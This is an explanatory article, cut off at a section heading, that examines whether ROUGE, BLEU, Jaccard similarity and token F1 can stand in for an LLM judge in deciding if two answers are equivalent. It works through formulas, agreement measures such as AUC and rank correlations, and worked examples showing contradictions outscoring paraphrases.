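# Can ROUGE, BLEU and Jaccard similarity replace an LLM judge in deciding whether two answers are equivalent?

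## What equivalence means and how a substitute for a judge is tested

Researchers who evaluate language models often have to decide whether two answers to the same question mean the same thing. A benchmark compares a model's answer with a reference answer that is assumed to be correct. A study of model confidence might sample ten answers to a question and count how many different ones there are. People judge equivalence well but slowly. An LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to do this task, is faster, but it still has to run every pair of answers through billions of parameters. An overlap metric needs very little computation because it is a formula that scores two texts by the words they share. The best known are ROUGE, which was developed to evaluate summaries, and BLEU, which was developed to evaluate machine translation. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, the proportion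 of all the distinct words in two texts that appear in both.

Suppose someone asks what happens to the volume of water when it freezes, and the reference answer is "The volume of the water increases by about nine percent." One model replies "It expands roughly 9%," which is right. Another replies "The volume of the water decreases by about nine percent," which is wrong. Token F1, an overlap metric that averages the share of each text's words found in the other, is 0 for the right reply because it has no words in common with the reference, and 0.9 for the wrong one because nine of its ten words match.

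A constructed case like this proves only that the failure is possible. Most right answers reuse some of the expected words, and most wrong answers are wrong in more than one word, so an overlap metric might still agree with a judge nearly all the time. Whether it does has to be tested, and the result depends on how "the same" is defined, whose verdict counts as the truth, and how agreement is measured.

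### Matching, agreement and quality

The file answer above is a reference, and the two replies are candidates. Matching a candidate to a reference is the usual task in benchmarks. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes each question as having a set of correct answers, and the grader decides whether the response belongs to that set. If the set has one member with one wording, string comparison is enough. In ordinary language the set contains too many paraphrases to list, so the grader checks whether the response is equivalent to the reference, given the question.

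Two answers sampled from a model have no reference to be compared with, so the task is to decide whether they agree with each other. They can agree and both be wrong. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses this decision to compute an uncertainty estimate, a score that predicts whether a model's answer is wrong. In its example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy (a measure of spread) is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Counting the two Paris answers as one lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects how unsure the model is.

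Rating quality is a different task, in which the grader scores a response on its own merits, such as correctness, helpfulness or style, often with nothing to compare it to. Chandak and colleagues use "LLM-as-a-judge" only for grading without a reference, while many other papers use the phrase for matching a response to a reference. Matching was much more reliable on the MATH benchmark, where Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with a rule-based checker using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the reference in its prompt and 0.72 without it. Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 as a matcher.

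The same drop occurs with a much newer model. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells whose correct values they could compute from a database. Cohen's κ, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.982 when the prompt included the computed answer and 0.557 when it contained only the question and the candidate. Adding retrieved passages from the literature raised the lower figure only to 0.576. Evidence that LLM judges are unreliable therefore often comes from grading without a reference answer, which overlap metrics cannot do because they need a second text to compare with the candidate.

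Matching an answer to a reference can fail when a question has many right answers. A correct answer to "Name a French river", for example, may name a different river from the reference. Chandak and colleagues removed such questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks before testing their matchers, and lost more than half the data. They also mention tasks where verifying an answer directly is simpler than matching it. For example, checking that a graph contains a cycle takes less work than deciding whether it is the reference graph with its nodes relabelled.

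### Symmetric and one-way equivalence

Two answers to a question are equivalent when either would serve the asker as well as the other. This relation is symmetric, meaning that the order of the two answers makes no difference. Kuhn and colleagues define equivalence as symmetric, and also as reflexive (every answer is equivalent to itself) and transitive (if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C). These properties allow a set of answers to be divided into groups with one meaning each.

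*Semantic Uncertainty* tests equivalence by two-way entailment. An NLI model, which classifies one text as entailing, contradicting or being neutral towards another, runs once in each direction, and the two answers count as equivalent only if both verdicts are "entailment". This test is strict, as an example from a successor paper, *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), shows. Two responses both name the key traits of mammals, and the second adds "like humans and dogs". The first does not entail the second, so the test counts them as different, although both answer the question correctly.

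Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, chose a one-way relation instead. A candidate is good in place of the reference if it meets two conditions, both judged in the light of the question and its context:

- it contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains, and omits none of it;
- it adds nothing misleading, and no excess of superfluous detail.

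Their raters first judged whether the second answer was completely different from the first. If it was not, they judged whether replacing the first answer with the second would give the asker at least the same information. A pair counted as equivalent only if the answer to the first question was "no" and the answer to the second was "yes". The instructions left out the word "equivalence" because raters might have interpreted it in different ways.

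Under this definition, the order of the two answers matters. For example, the reference answer to why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species is just "location". A candidate answer that explains the location, on the border of several big floral regions, improves on the reference and gets full credit. If the roles are swapped, the pair fails because "location" alone leaves out relevant information. Token F1 is 0.14 in both orders, and Jaccard similarity is also symmetric, so no cut-off on either score can distinguish the two cases. A study with one-way labels and a study with two-way labels can therefore reach different verdicts on the same metric, especially when models write longer answers than the reference.

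Whether two answers are equivalent also depends on the question. For "What types of teachers are retiring the most?", the reference answer is "secondary school teachers", and "secondary school" is equivalent because the question is already about teachers. Bulian and colleagues point out that the two answers would differ if the question were about schools. Token F1 is 0.8 in both cases because its formula doesn't use the question. When the question is asked can matter too. In another example from Bulian and colleagues, "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to a question about the last Olympics only if someone asks it in June 2022.

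Entailment also depends on the question. "Paris" on its own is not a statement, so it entails nothing about France. Kuhn and colleagues therefore join the question to each answer before passing the pair to the NLI model.

Code and mathematics permit stricter definitions. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every permitted input, and two expressions are equivalent if they always have the same value. A program can at least partly check these conditions by running tests or manipulating symbols. The machine-learning researcher Raschka recommends using a canonical form or an executable check directly where one defines correctness, and a judge when valid answers vary in content and presentation. Comparing numbers also requires a rule for how much they may differ. Han and colleagues accepted a single looked-up value within about 1% of the computed one and a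 median within 5%, but required counts to match exactly.

### What an LLM judge receives and returns

An LLM judge consists of a prompt, a model and a way of reading the reply. For matching, the prompt usually contains the question, the reference, the candidate and an instruction. For *CUS-QA*, a set of questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) used a prompt with these four parts, which asked whether the answer was correct. The judge gave a binary verdict, and a system's score was the share of its answers marked correct. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) uses a prompt that lists all the expected answers and asks whether the proposed answer, within the context of the question, would "mean the same as any of the expected answers".

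The prompt changes when the judge compares two sampled answers. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) gives the judge the question and two possible answers, and allows only "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" as a reply. Entailment has a direction, so a symmetric verdict takes two calls, one in each direction. Other prompts add a rubric or supporting documents. Han and colleagues gave the judge their tolerance rule and the computed answer, and removed the structured data from the end of each candidate so that the judge could not infer anything from its format.

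An LLM judge takes more computation than a formula because it has to process the whole prompt, including the instruction and question, and then generate a reply, while a formula only splits two texts into words and counts matches. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) compared seven candidate judges on 93 hand-graded answers. Qwen3-8B agreed with the human grades on 95% of them and took 1.09 seconds per response. Gemma-4-12B agreed on 96% and took 1.70 seconds. Step-by-step reasoning took about ten times as long, did not improve agreement, and left nearly a fifth of the responses without a readable verdict.

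The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers per question. Ten answers to a question make 45 pairs, so a thousand such questions make 45,000. At 1.09 seconds per pair, comparing them one after another takes more than 13 hours, or twice that if every pair needs checking in both directions. A laptop computes the word overlaps in seconds. Grouping equivalent answers reduces the number of comparisons, because a new answer needs checking against only one member of each existing group, but if no two answers are equivalent, every pair must still be compared.

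The saving matters less when a benchmark grades each answer once. Chandak and colleagues calculated the cost of evaluating 17 models and found that matching added little to the cost of generating the answers. With most matchers, the total was lower than for a multiple-choice test, where models wrote longer responses. The case for a cheap substitute is therefore strongest when comparisons vastly outnumber answers or the same comparison has to be run repeatedly.

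An LLM judge's verdicts are also an imperfect standard. In the speech study, an instruction not to reward verbose answers lowered agreement from 92% to 89%. Some disagreements were not the judge's mistakes. For example, one reference answer listed only one of the two properties named in a recording, so human graders marked every complete answer wrong. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared an LLM's and an NLI model's groupings of sampled answers with human groupings, and found pairwise agreement of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for both. An overlap metric that reproduced an LLM judge perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes, so it matters whether a study's labels come from people, a model or an executable check.

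### Rank correlation and AUC

Overlap metrics return a number and most judges return a yes or no, so studies compare them by checking whether they produce the same ordering.

Spearman's rho replaces every value by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ and $n$ is the number of items. Kendall's tau goes through all pairs of items and counts those that both orderings place the same way round ($C$) and those that they place in opposite ways ($D$). Without ties,

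$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Rho and tau both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Suppose people rank four systems A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them A, C, B, D. Two systems are each one place off, so rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Because the two coefficients give different values for the same rankings, a rho from one paper is not comparable with a tau from another.

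For yes/no labels the more natural measure is the AUC, also written AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen equivalent pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-equivalent pair, with a tie counting as half. Take three equivalent pairs with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.0, and three non-equivalent pairs with scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.0. There are nine comparisons:

| Equivalent pair's score | Against 0.7 | Against 0.2 | Against 0.0 | Sum |
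|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total is 5.5 out of 9, an AUC of 0.61. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect ordering would get 1. Most of the lost points come from the equivalent pair that scored 0.0. Like "It expands roughly 9%", it is a paraphrase with no shared words, so it can at best tie with other pairs that score 0.0.

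AUC does not depend on how many of the pairs are equivalent. Spearman's rho against yes/no labels does. If a share $p$ of a large set of pairs is equivalent and no two scores are tied, then

$$\rho = (2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

A metric that ranks every equivalent pair above every non-equivalent pair gets a rho of 0.87 when half the pairs are equivalent and 0.52 when a tenth are. A low correlation can therefore result from the share of equivalent pairs in the data as well as from the metric.

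Both measures depend on how hard the non-equivalent pairs are. If a study builds them by pairing answers to unrelated questions, almost any overlap metric will separate them from real matches. A study of whether a metric can replace a judge should instead use wrong answers to the same question, such as the one about water shrinking by nine percent. Papers on uncertainty estimates also use AUROC for a different purpose, usually to measure how well the uncertainty estimate separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

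### From an ordering to a decision

To replace a judge's yes-or-no verdict, a metric needs a threshold, the score above which a pair counts as equivalent. AUC depends only on how the scores rank the pairs, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold. For example, a metric might give three equivalent pairs 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and three non-equivalent pairs 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Its AUC would be 1, the maximum. But a threshold of 0.5 would label all six pairs non-equivalent and get half of them wrong, while a threshold of 0.3 would get all six right.

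In real data, the choice of threshold affects a metric's agreement with human judges enough to matter. On the development data of Bulian and colleagues, token F1 matched human verdicts on 75.6% of pairs at a threshold of 0.5 and on 84.4% at a threshold tuned on separate training labels, although the ordering of the pairs was the same. Tuning requires labeled pairs, and a new kind of question may need new labels, because there is no reason to expect the same threshold to suit both one-word answers and whole paragraphs.

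AUC does not depend on the share of pairs that are equivalent, but that share affects how often a threshold's "equivalent" verdicts are right. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of equivalent pairs and 10% of non-equivalent ones. If 5 pairs in 100 are equivalent, it accepts on average 4.5 equivalent pairs and 9.5 non-equivalent ones, so about two thirds of its "equivalent" verdicts are wrong. On a balanced set, 90% of those verdicts would be right.

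### Single pairs and whole systems

Many evaluations use only the average of the verdicts, to learn which model is better. Ranking models correctly is a different task from judging single answers correctly, and Libovický and colleagues measured both on their text questions. For ranking models, ROUGE-L (a ROUGE variant based on the longest common sequence of words) had an average Spearman correlation of 0.833 with human judgements of correctness, and their LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, had 0.950. On individual answers, the correlations with the human verdict were 0.477 for ROUGE-L and 0.790 for the judge. The coefficients are of different kinds and the rankings cover only a handful of models, so the exact size of the drop means little. Still, ROUGE-L was far behind the judge on single answers, and the ranking results alone would have made it look like a near-substitute.

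Averaging hides errors that cancel out. In an unusually clear case from the solar-cell study, Claude Opus 5.5 graded answers with retrieved passages but no reference. It put the overall accuracy of the answers at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, yet it had rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. These errors nearly cancelled because wrong answers were about four times as common as correct ones. Its ranking of the six systems was also nearly right, with 14 of the 15 pairs in the correct order (a tau of 0.87).

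Errors cancel like this only by luck, and they fail to cancel when they raise one system's score more than the others'. Without a reference or passages, the same judge put the best system's accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. The smaller Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers from a model that used no retrieval, and so ranked that model first, although its true accuracy of 4.2% was the lowest of the six. Tau fell to 0.07. Han and colleagues were testing judges, but the same arithmetic applies to overlap metrics, which may give higher scores to whichever model phrases its answers like the references.

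A metric can also separate good matches from bad ones but be of little use for ranking models. *RECOM* (2026) scored five models' answers to open-ended Reddit questions against several references per question. Every model scored higher with its real answers than with the same answers shuffled among the questions. On BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, real answers scored 21.1% to 22.6% and shuffled ones 15.6% to 17.6%. But the five models scored within about 1.5 points of each other, and their order changed with the variant of BLEU or ROUGE. Falcon3-10B led on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, while Qwen2.5-7B led on BLEU-4 and ROUGE-2.

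*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the common metrics were validated in the papers that introduced them. BLEU was tested on machine translation and ROUGE on summarisation, and both papers reported correlation with human judgement at the level of whole systems. These results are not evidence that either metric can tell whether two particular answers to a question say the same thing.

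## How ROUGE, BLEU and Jaccard are computed and what they cannot detect

Overlap metrics differ in whether they match single words or longer sequences, and in the total by which they divide the matches. Much of their behaviour follows from these two choices, so it holds for any dataset. Most examples below compare the reference "the drug is safe for children" with the candidates "the drug is not safe for children", which contradicts it, and "kids can take this medicine without risk", which means the same thing.

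### Jaccard similarity and token F1

Jaccard similarity, which the botanist Paul Jaccard devised to compare the plant species of different places, treats each answer as a set of words. Repeated words count once and word order has no effect. For two word sets $A$ and $B$,

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The reference has six distinct words. The contradicting candidate has the same six plus "not", so $J$ is 6/7, or 0.86. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, use Jaccard similarity to compare sampled answers with each other, and list its failure to capture word order and negation as limitations.

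Token F1 counts repeated words. If the reference has $m$ tokens, the candidate has $n$, and they share $s$, then precision is $P = s/n$, recall is $R = s/m$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2s}{m+n}.$$

The contradicting candidate gets 12/13, or 0.92.

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) made token F1 a standard score for question answering. Each of its more than 100,000 questions is answered by a span of words from a given Wikipedia passage, so a right answer often differs from the reference only in where the span begins or ends. People answering the same questions still reached an F1 of only 86.8% against each other's answers. The scoring ignores punctuation and articles and takes the best score over several references. *BOS Summary* (2026) still follows this procedure for QuAC, another set of questions with answers taken from a passage. When a language model answers in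 its own words rather than copying from a passage, token F1 has to score paraphrases that SQuAD's design mostly excluded.

### ROUGE

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, developed a family of metrics for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. The general term for a sequence of $n$ adjacent words is an n-gram. With one reference, the number of matches is

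$$M_n = \sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in the candidate},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in the reference}\big),$$

where $g$ runs over all n-grams of length $n$. Lin's ROUGE-N divides $M_n$ by the number of n-grams in the reference, which makes it a recall. The contradicting candidate contains all six words of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is a perfect 1. Four of the reference's five word pairs survive, because "not" breaks up only "is safe", and ROUGE-2 recall is 0.8.

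Recall suits summaries because it measures how much of the human summary the machine's summary covered. The summaries in Lin's tests also had target lengths, such as 10 or 100 words, which limited what a system could gain by writing more. Chatbot answers usually have no such limit, so many later studies report the F1 version, which also counts the share of the candidate found in the reference. For example, *StatLLM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare statistical programs. ROUGE-1 F1 is the same as token F1, apart from any differences in how the texts are cleaned. The contradicting candidate has six word pairs, four of which match, so its ROUGE-2 F1 is 8/11, or 0.73.

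ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A program finds it by filling in a grid. For the first $i$ words of one text and the first $j$ words of the other,

$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1,j-1)+1 & \text{if word } i \text{ equals word } j,\\ \max\big(L(i-1,j),\,L(i,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

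with zeros along the edges. The last cell holds the length of the LCS. Dividing it by $m$ gives recall and by $n$ gives precision, so the F1 version is $2\,\mathrm{LCS}/(m+n)$. Skipping over "not" leaves a common subsequence of six words, and ROUGE-L F1 is 12/13, the same as token F1. It can never be higher than token F1, and it is lower only when the shared words come in a different order.

Two papers can use the name "ROUGE-L" for different quantities. Lin's formula has a weight $\beta$ for recall, which he set so high in the summarisation tests that only recall affected the score. Song and colleagues set it to 1. For longer texts, Lin compared each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and combined the matches, so swapping two sentences did not change the score. If a program treats the whole answer as one sequence, the same swap lowers the score.

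No ROUGE variant consistently agrees best with human judgments. Oliva and colleagues describe a study of news summaries in which ROUGE-4 agreed most with people and ROUGE-1 least. In another study they describe, on different data, ROUGE-1 agreed most.

### BLEU

Human evaluation of a machine translation system could take weeks or months, while developers wanted to see the effect of daily changes. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed an automatic "understudy" for the human judges. With one reference, BLEU starts from the same match counts as ROUGE-N but divides them by the number of n-grams in the candidate, which makes it a precision:

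$$p_n = \frac{M_n}{\text{number of n-grams in the candidate}}.$$

The minimum in $M_n$, called clipping, prevents a candidate from gaining credit by repeating a common word. In the BLEU paper's example, the candidate is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat." All seven candidate words occur in the reference, but "the" occurs there only twice, so clipping lowers the precision from 7/7 to 2/7.

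BLEU combines the precisions for one to four words by their geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty (BP). For a candidate of length $c$ and a reference of length $r$,

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r,\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r.\end{cases}$$

Without the brevity penalty, very short candidates would score too high. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate translation, "of the", for a sentence whose reference translations have 16 to 18 words. Both its words and its only word pair occur in a reference, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ are 1. The brevity penalty for two words against 16 is $e^{-7}$, which is less than 0.001.

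For the contradicting candidate, $p_1$ is 6/7, $p_2$ is 4/6 and $p_3$ is 2/5. All four of its four-word sequences contain "not", so $p_4$ is 0, which makes the whole product 0. This score does not show that BLEU can detect negation, because "The drug is very safe for children" has the same precisions and also gets 0.

BLEU's geometric mean is zero if any of the precisions is zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare because they added up the matches from the whole test set before dividing, instead of scoring each sentence separately. They also applied the brevity penalty once to the whole set, since applying it to each sentence would punish small differences in length too heavily when sentences are short. Neither protection applies when BLEU is used to compare two single answers.

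The original tests compared BLEU's scores for whole systems with human ratings, using only five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people. The correlation was 0.99 for judges who read only the English and 0.96 for judges who also knew Chinese. Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only when averaged over a test set. BLEU penalises "East Asian economy" if all the references have "economy of East Asia", and they relied on such errors affecting all systems alike.

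### High scores for contradictions, zeros for paraphrases

These are the scores of both candidates against "the drug is safe for children", with all words kept as they are:

| Metric | "the drug is not safe for children" | "kids can take this medicine without risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0 |
| Token F1, ROUGE-1 F1 | 12/13 = 0.92 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 6/6 = 1 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 8/11 = 0.73 | 0 |
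| ROUGE-L F1 | 12/13 = 0.92 | 0 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0 |

All the metrics except BLEU-4 put the contradiction far above the paraphrase, and BLEU-4 ties them.

An overlap metric checks only whether words match, so replacing one unmatched word with another doesn't change any score in the table. "Not safe", "very safe" and "reportedly safe" therefore get the same score on each metric, and no threshold can separate them.

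One word changes the score less as the answer gets longer. Inserting "not" into a sentence of $n$ words gives a token F1 of $2n/(2n+1)$, which is 0.92 for six words and 0.99 for fifty. BLEU-4 gave the short contradiction 0, but it gives about 0.95 when "not" is inserted in the middle of a fifty-word sentence with no repeated phrases, because only four of the candidate's 48 four-word sequences contain "not".

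Metrics that take account of word order can still give a higher score to a sentence with the wrong meaning. Lin illustrates ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, whereas ROUGE-2 gives them the same score because each shares only "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L ranks them correctly because the good candidate keeps the original order. If the good candidate is passive, "the gunman was killed by police", its ROUGE-L score falls to 0.4, while the false "the gunman killed police" gets 0.5. The false sentence also scores higher on ROUGE-2 F1 (0.33 to 0.25) and on token F1 (1 to 0.8), the latter because it has exactly the same words as the reference.

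Pairs without a shared word cause a different problem, because they all tie at zero. *Quasar* (2017), which introduced a set of trivia questions, reports that its human testers lost credit for answering "0" when the reference was "zero". Such ties limit the AUC. If a share $u$ of the equivalent pairs and a share $v$ of the non-equivalent pairs score zero, the best possible AUC is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = 1 - u + \frac{uv}{2}.$$

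Equivalent pairs with some overlap can at best score above every non-equivalent pair, which contributes $1-u$ to the AUC. Equivalent pairs with no overlap score zero, so they can only tie with the non-equivalent pairs that also score zero, which contributes $uv/2$. If a fifth of the equivalent pairs ($u = 0.2$) and half of the non-equivalent pairs ($v = 0.5$) share no words, the AUC cannot exceed 0.85, however well the metric orders the rest.

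### Why Jaccard and F1 rank pairs identically

Studies often report Jaccard similarity and token F1 side by side as if they were separate evidence. On sets of words they contain the same information. Let the sets have $a$ and $b$ words, of which $s$ are shared. Then $J = s/(a+b-s)$, and adding 1 gives $1 + J = (a+b)/(a+b-s)$. Dividing $2J$ by this yields

$$\frac{2J}{1+J} = \frac{2s}{a+b} = F_1.$$

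For the drug example, $J = 6/7$ gives $F_1 = 12/13$, as before. F1 always rises when $J$ rises, so the two scores rank any set of pairs in the same order, with the same ties. This means they have the same Spearman correlation, Kendall correlation and AUC against any set of labels. An F1 threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to a Jaccard threshold of 1/3, so a study that uses 0.5 for both applies a stricter test with Jaccard.

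The identity holds exactly only if both scores treat repeated words the same way. Jaccard normally ignores repetition, while token F1 counts it. This makes little difference for short answers but more for long texts and for program code, where the same tokens recur often. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation can also differ, because the two scores are related nonlinearly.

Jaccard and F1 can rank two models differently by average score even when they put the individual answers in the same order. Suppose one model's two answers both have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 to their references, and another model's answers have 1 and 0.1. The second model has the higher average Jaccard, 0.55 against 0.50. The first model's answers each have an F1 of 0.67, while the second's have 1 and 0.18, so the first model has the higher average F1, 0.67 against 0.59.

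### Differences in length

Two texts cannot share more tokens than the shorter one contains. For a reference of $m$ tokens and a candidate of $n$, this limits token F1 to

$$F_1 \le \frac{2\min(m,n)}{m+n}.$$

If the reference is "Sir Isaac Newton", a correct 60-token answer that includes the full name has a unigram F1 of 6/63, or just under 0.1, while the wrong answer "Sir Isaac Pitman" gets 0.67. A candidate at least three times as long as the reference cannot score above 0.5, even if it contains every word of the reference. ROUGE-L F1 has the same limit. Jaccard has a stricter one. If neither text repeats a word, it cannot exceed the shorter length divided by the longer, which is 0.05 in the Newton example.

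ROUGE recall does not have this limit, but it is 1 for any answer that contains the reference, so "Either Newton or Leibniz" scores 1 whichever name is the reference. An alternative is to shorten the candidate before scoring it. When a model reasons before it answers, *BOS Summary* scores only the text that follows "Answer:". That works if the model follows the format and the final answer is about as long as the reference.

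BLEU-4 is undefined when the candidate answer has fewer than four words, even if it is identical to the reference. Such an answer contains no four-word sequence, so the denominator of $p_4$ is zero. Some programs return 0 in this case, and others use only the sequence lengths that the candidate contains. Since many question-answering references have one to three words, this choice can affect a large part of a dataset.

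### Swapped answers and inconsistent groups

BLEU can change when the two answers swap places, unlike token F1, Jaccard and the F1 versions of ROUGE, because it divides by the candidate's length and penalises only candidates that are too short. Suppose one answer contains all the words of another and is $k$ times as long. BLEU-1, which uses only single words, is then $1/k$ with the longer answer as the candidate and $e^{1-k}$ with the shorter one. For $k = 2$ these scores are 0.50 and 0.37, and for $k = 4$ they are 0.25 and 0.05. A researcher who compares two sampled answers with BLEU therefore has to pick an order or average the two scores.

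An asymmetric metric is useful if equivalence is defined as one-way. In the Warsaw example from Bulian and colleagues, ROUGE-1 recall is 1 when the full explanation is the candidate and the word "location" is the reference, and about 0.08 when the two are swapped. But recall would also be 1 for a false explanation that contained the word "location".

A symmetric score still does not guarantee consistent groups. Consider three answers to the question of who can use a product:

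- A: "safe for children"
- B: "safe for children and adults"
- C: "safe for adults"

The Jaccard similarity is 0.6 between answers A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 0.5 between A and C. With a threshold of 0.55, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. Matching is therefore not transitive, and the number of groups can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a program compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group. If A comes first, B joins it and C starts a second group. If B comes first, A and C both join it, so there is only one group. If each answer has a weight of one third, the entropy is 0.64 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the same three answers can indicate either some uncertainty or none.

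This is not peculiar to overlap metrics. Lin and colleagues point out that equivalence as judged by an NLI model, or by any other measure, need not be transitive either. They avoid the threshold by estimating the number of meanings directly from the similarities. Put the pairwise similarities in a matrix $W$, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of its row sums. If $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$, the estimate is

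$$U = \sum_k \max(0,\,1-\lambda_k).$$

The estimate equals 1 when all the answers have similarity 1 to each other, and it equals the number of answers when none of them share a word. For A, B and C it is 1.41, whatever their order. This solves the grouping problem, but the estimate is accurate only if the similarities are. "Safe for children" and "not safe for children" have a Jaccard similarity of 0.75, so the formula gives 1.14 meanings, close to complete agreement.

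### Tokenisation, stemming, stop words and smoothing

The formulas don't specify what counts as a word. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the same translations using several common ways of splitting and cleaning the text. The scores differed by up to 1.8 points on BLEU's 100-point scale for one language pair, and by about 1 point on average, more than many of the improvements that papers reported. To fix this, Post wrote SacreBLEU, a program that splits the text itself and prints the settings it used. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls SacreBLEU the gold standard for published scores.

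The effect on a single short answer can be much larger. If a program splits only at spaces and keeps capitals, "The" and "children." in "The drug is safe for children." do not match the reference. Token F1 drops to 0.67, below the 0.92 for the contradiction. SQuAD-style cleaning raises it to 1, but can also delete meaningful characters. Lowercasing and then removing articles turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis", and removing punctuation turns 3.5 into 35.

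Stemming reduces words to a common stem, so that "killed" matches "kill". It raises the ROUGE-L score of "police kill the gunman" against the reference "police killed the gunman" from 0.75 to 1. It does not match synonyms such as "kids" and "children", and it can merge unrelated words, as when the widely used Porter stemmer gives "universe" and "university" the same stem.

Another common step is to remove stop words, which are frequent words such as "the" and "of" that carry little content. Many English stop-word lists include "not". With such a list, "the drug is safe for children" and "the drug is not safe for children" both become "drug safe children", so every ROUGE score and the Jaccard similarity rise to 1.

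Lin's tests show that removing stop words can nevertheless help ROUGE rank summarisation systems, but it may be the wrong setting for short texts. For 100-word summaries of several documents from 2001, it raised the correlation of ROUGE-1 with human ratings from 0.48 to 0.86, using one reference. For summaries of about ten words from 2003, which are closer in length to typical answers, it lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.90.

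Smoothing replaces BLEU's zero match counts with small positive numbers, so that one missing four-word match no longer wipes out the score. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, tested seven methods. Applying three of them to the drug example gives very different results:

| Smoothing method | Contradiction | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
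| None | 0 | 0 |
| Replace zero match counts with 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Add 1 to matches and totals for two or more words | 0.50 | 0 |
| Replace successive zero counts with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Every method scores the contradiction higher than the paraphrase. The paraphrase's small positive scores also don't reflect its meaning, because any other seven-word candidate with no matches would get the same score. These methods therefore use only length to separate candidates that would otherwise tie at zero.

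For translations into English, smoothing raised the sentence-level Kendall correlation with human preferences from 0.165 to between 0.224 and 0.236, depending on the method. Counting ties as half, Chen and Cherry's best method put about 62% of translation pairs in the order people preferred, compared with 58% without smoothing. For whole translation systems, the Spearman correlation was 0.887 without smoothing and with every smoothing method.

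## Overlap scores against human labels

Overlap metrics can rate a contradiction above a paraphrase, but how much this matters depends on the answers that people and models actually give. The most direct test compares the scores with the verdicts of people who have read both answers. Two studies of short answers, from 2021 and 2022, found that the scores agree moderately well with human verdicts when the answers share some words, but provide almost no information when they share none. Studies from 2025 and 2026 repeated the test on answers from large language models, which are usually longer.

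### Pairs with and without shared words

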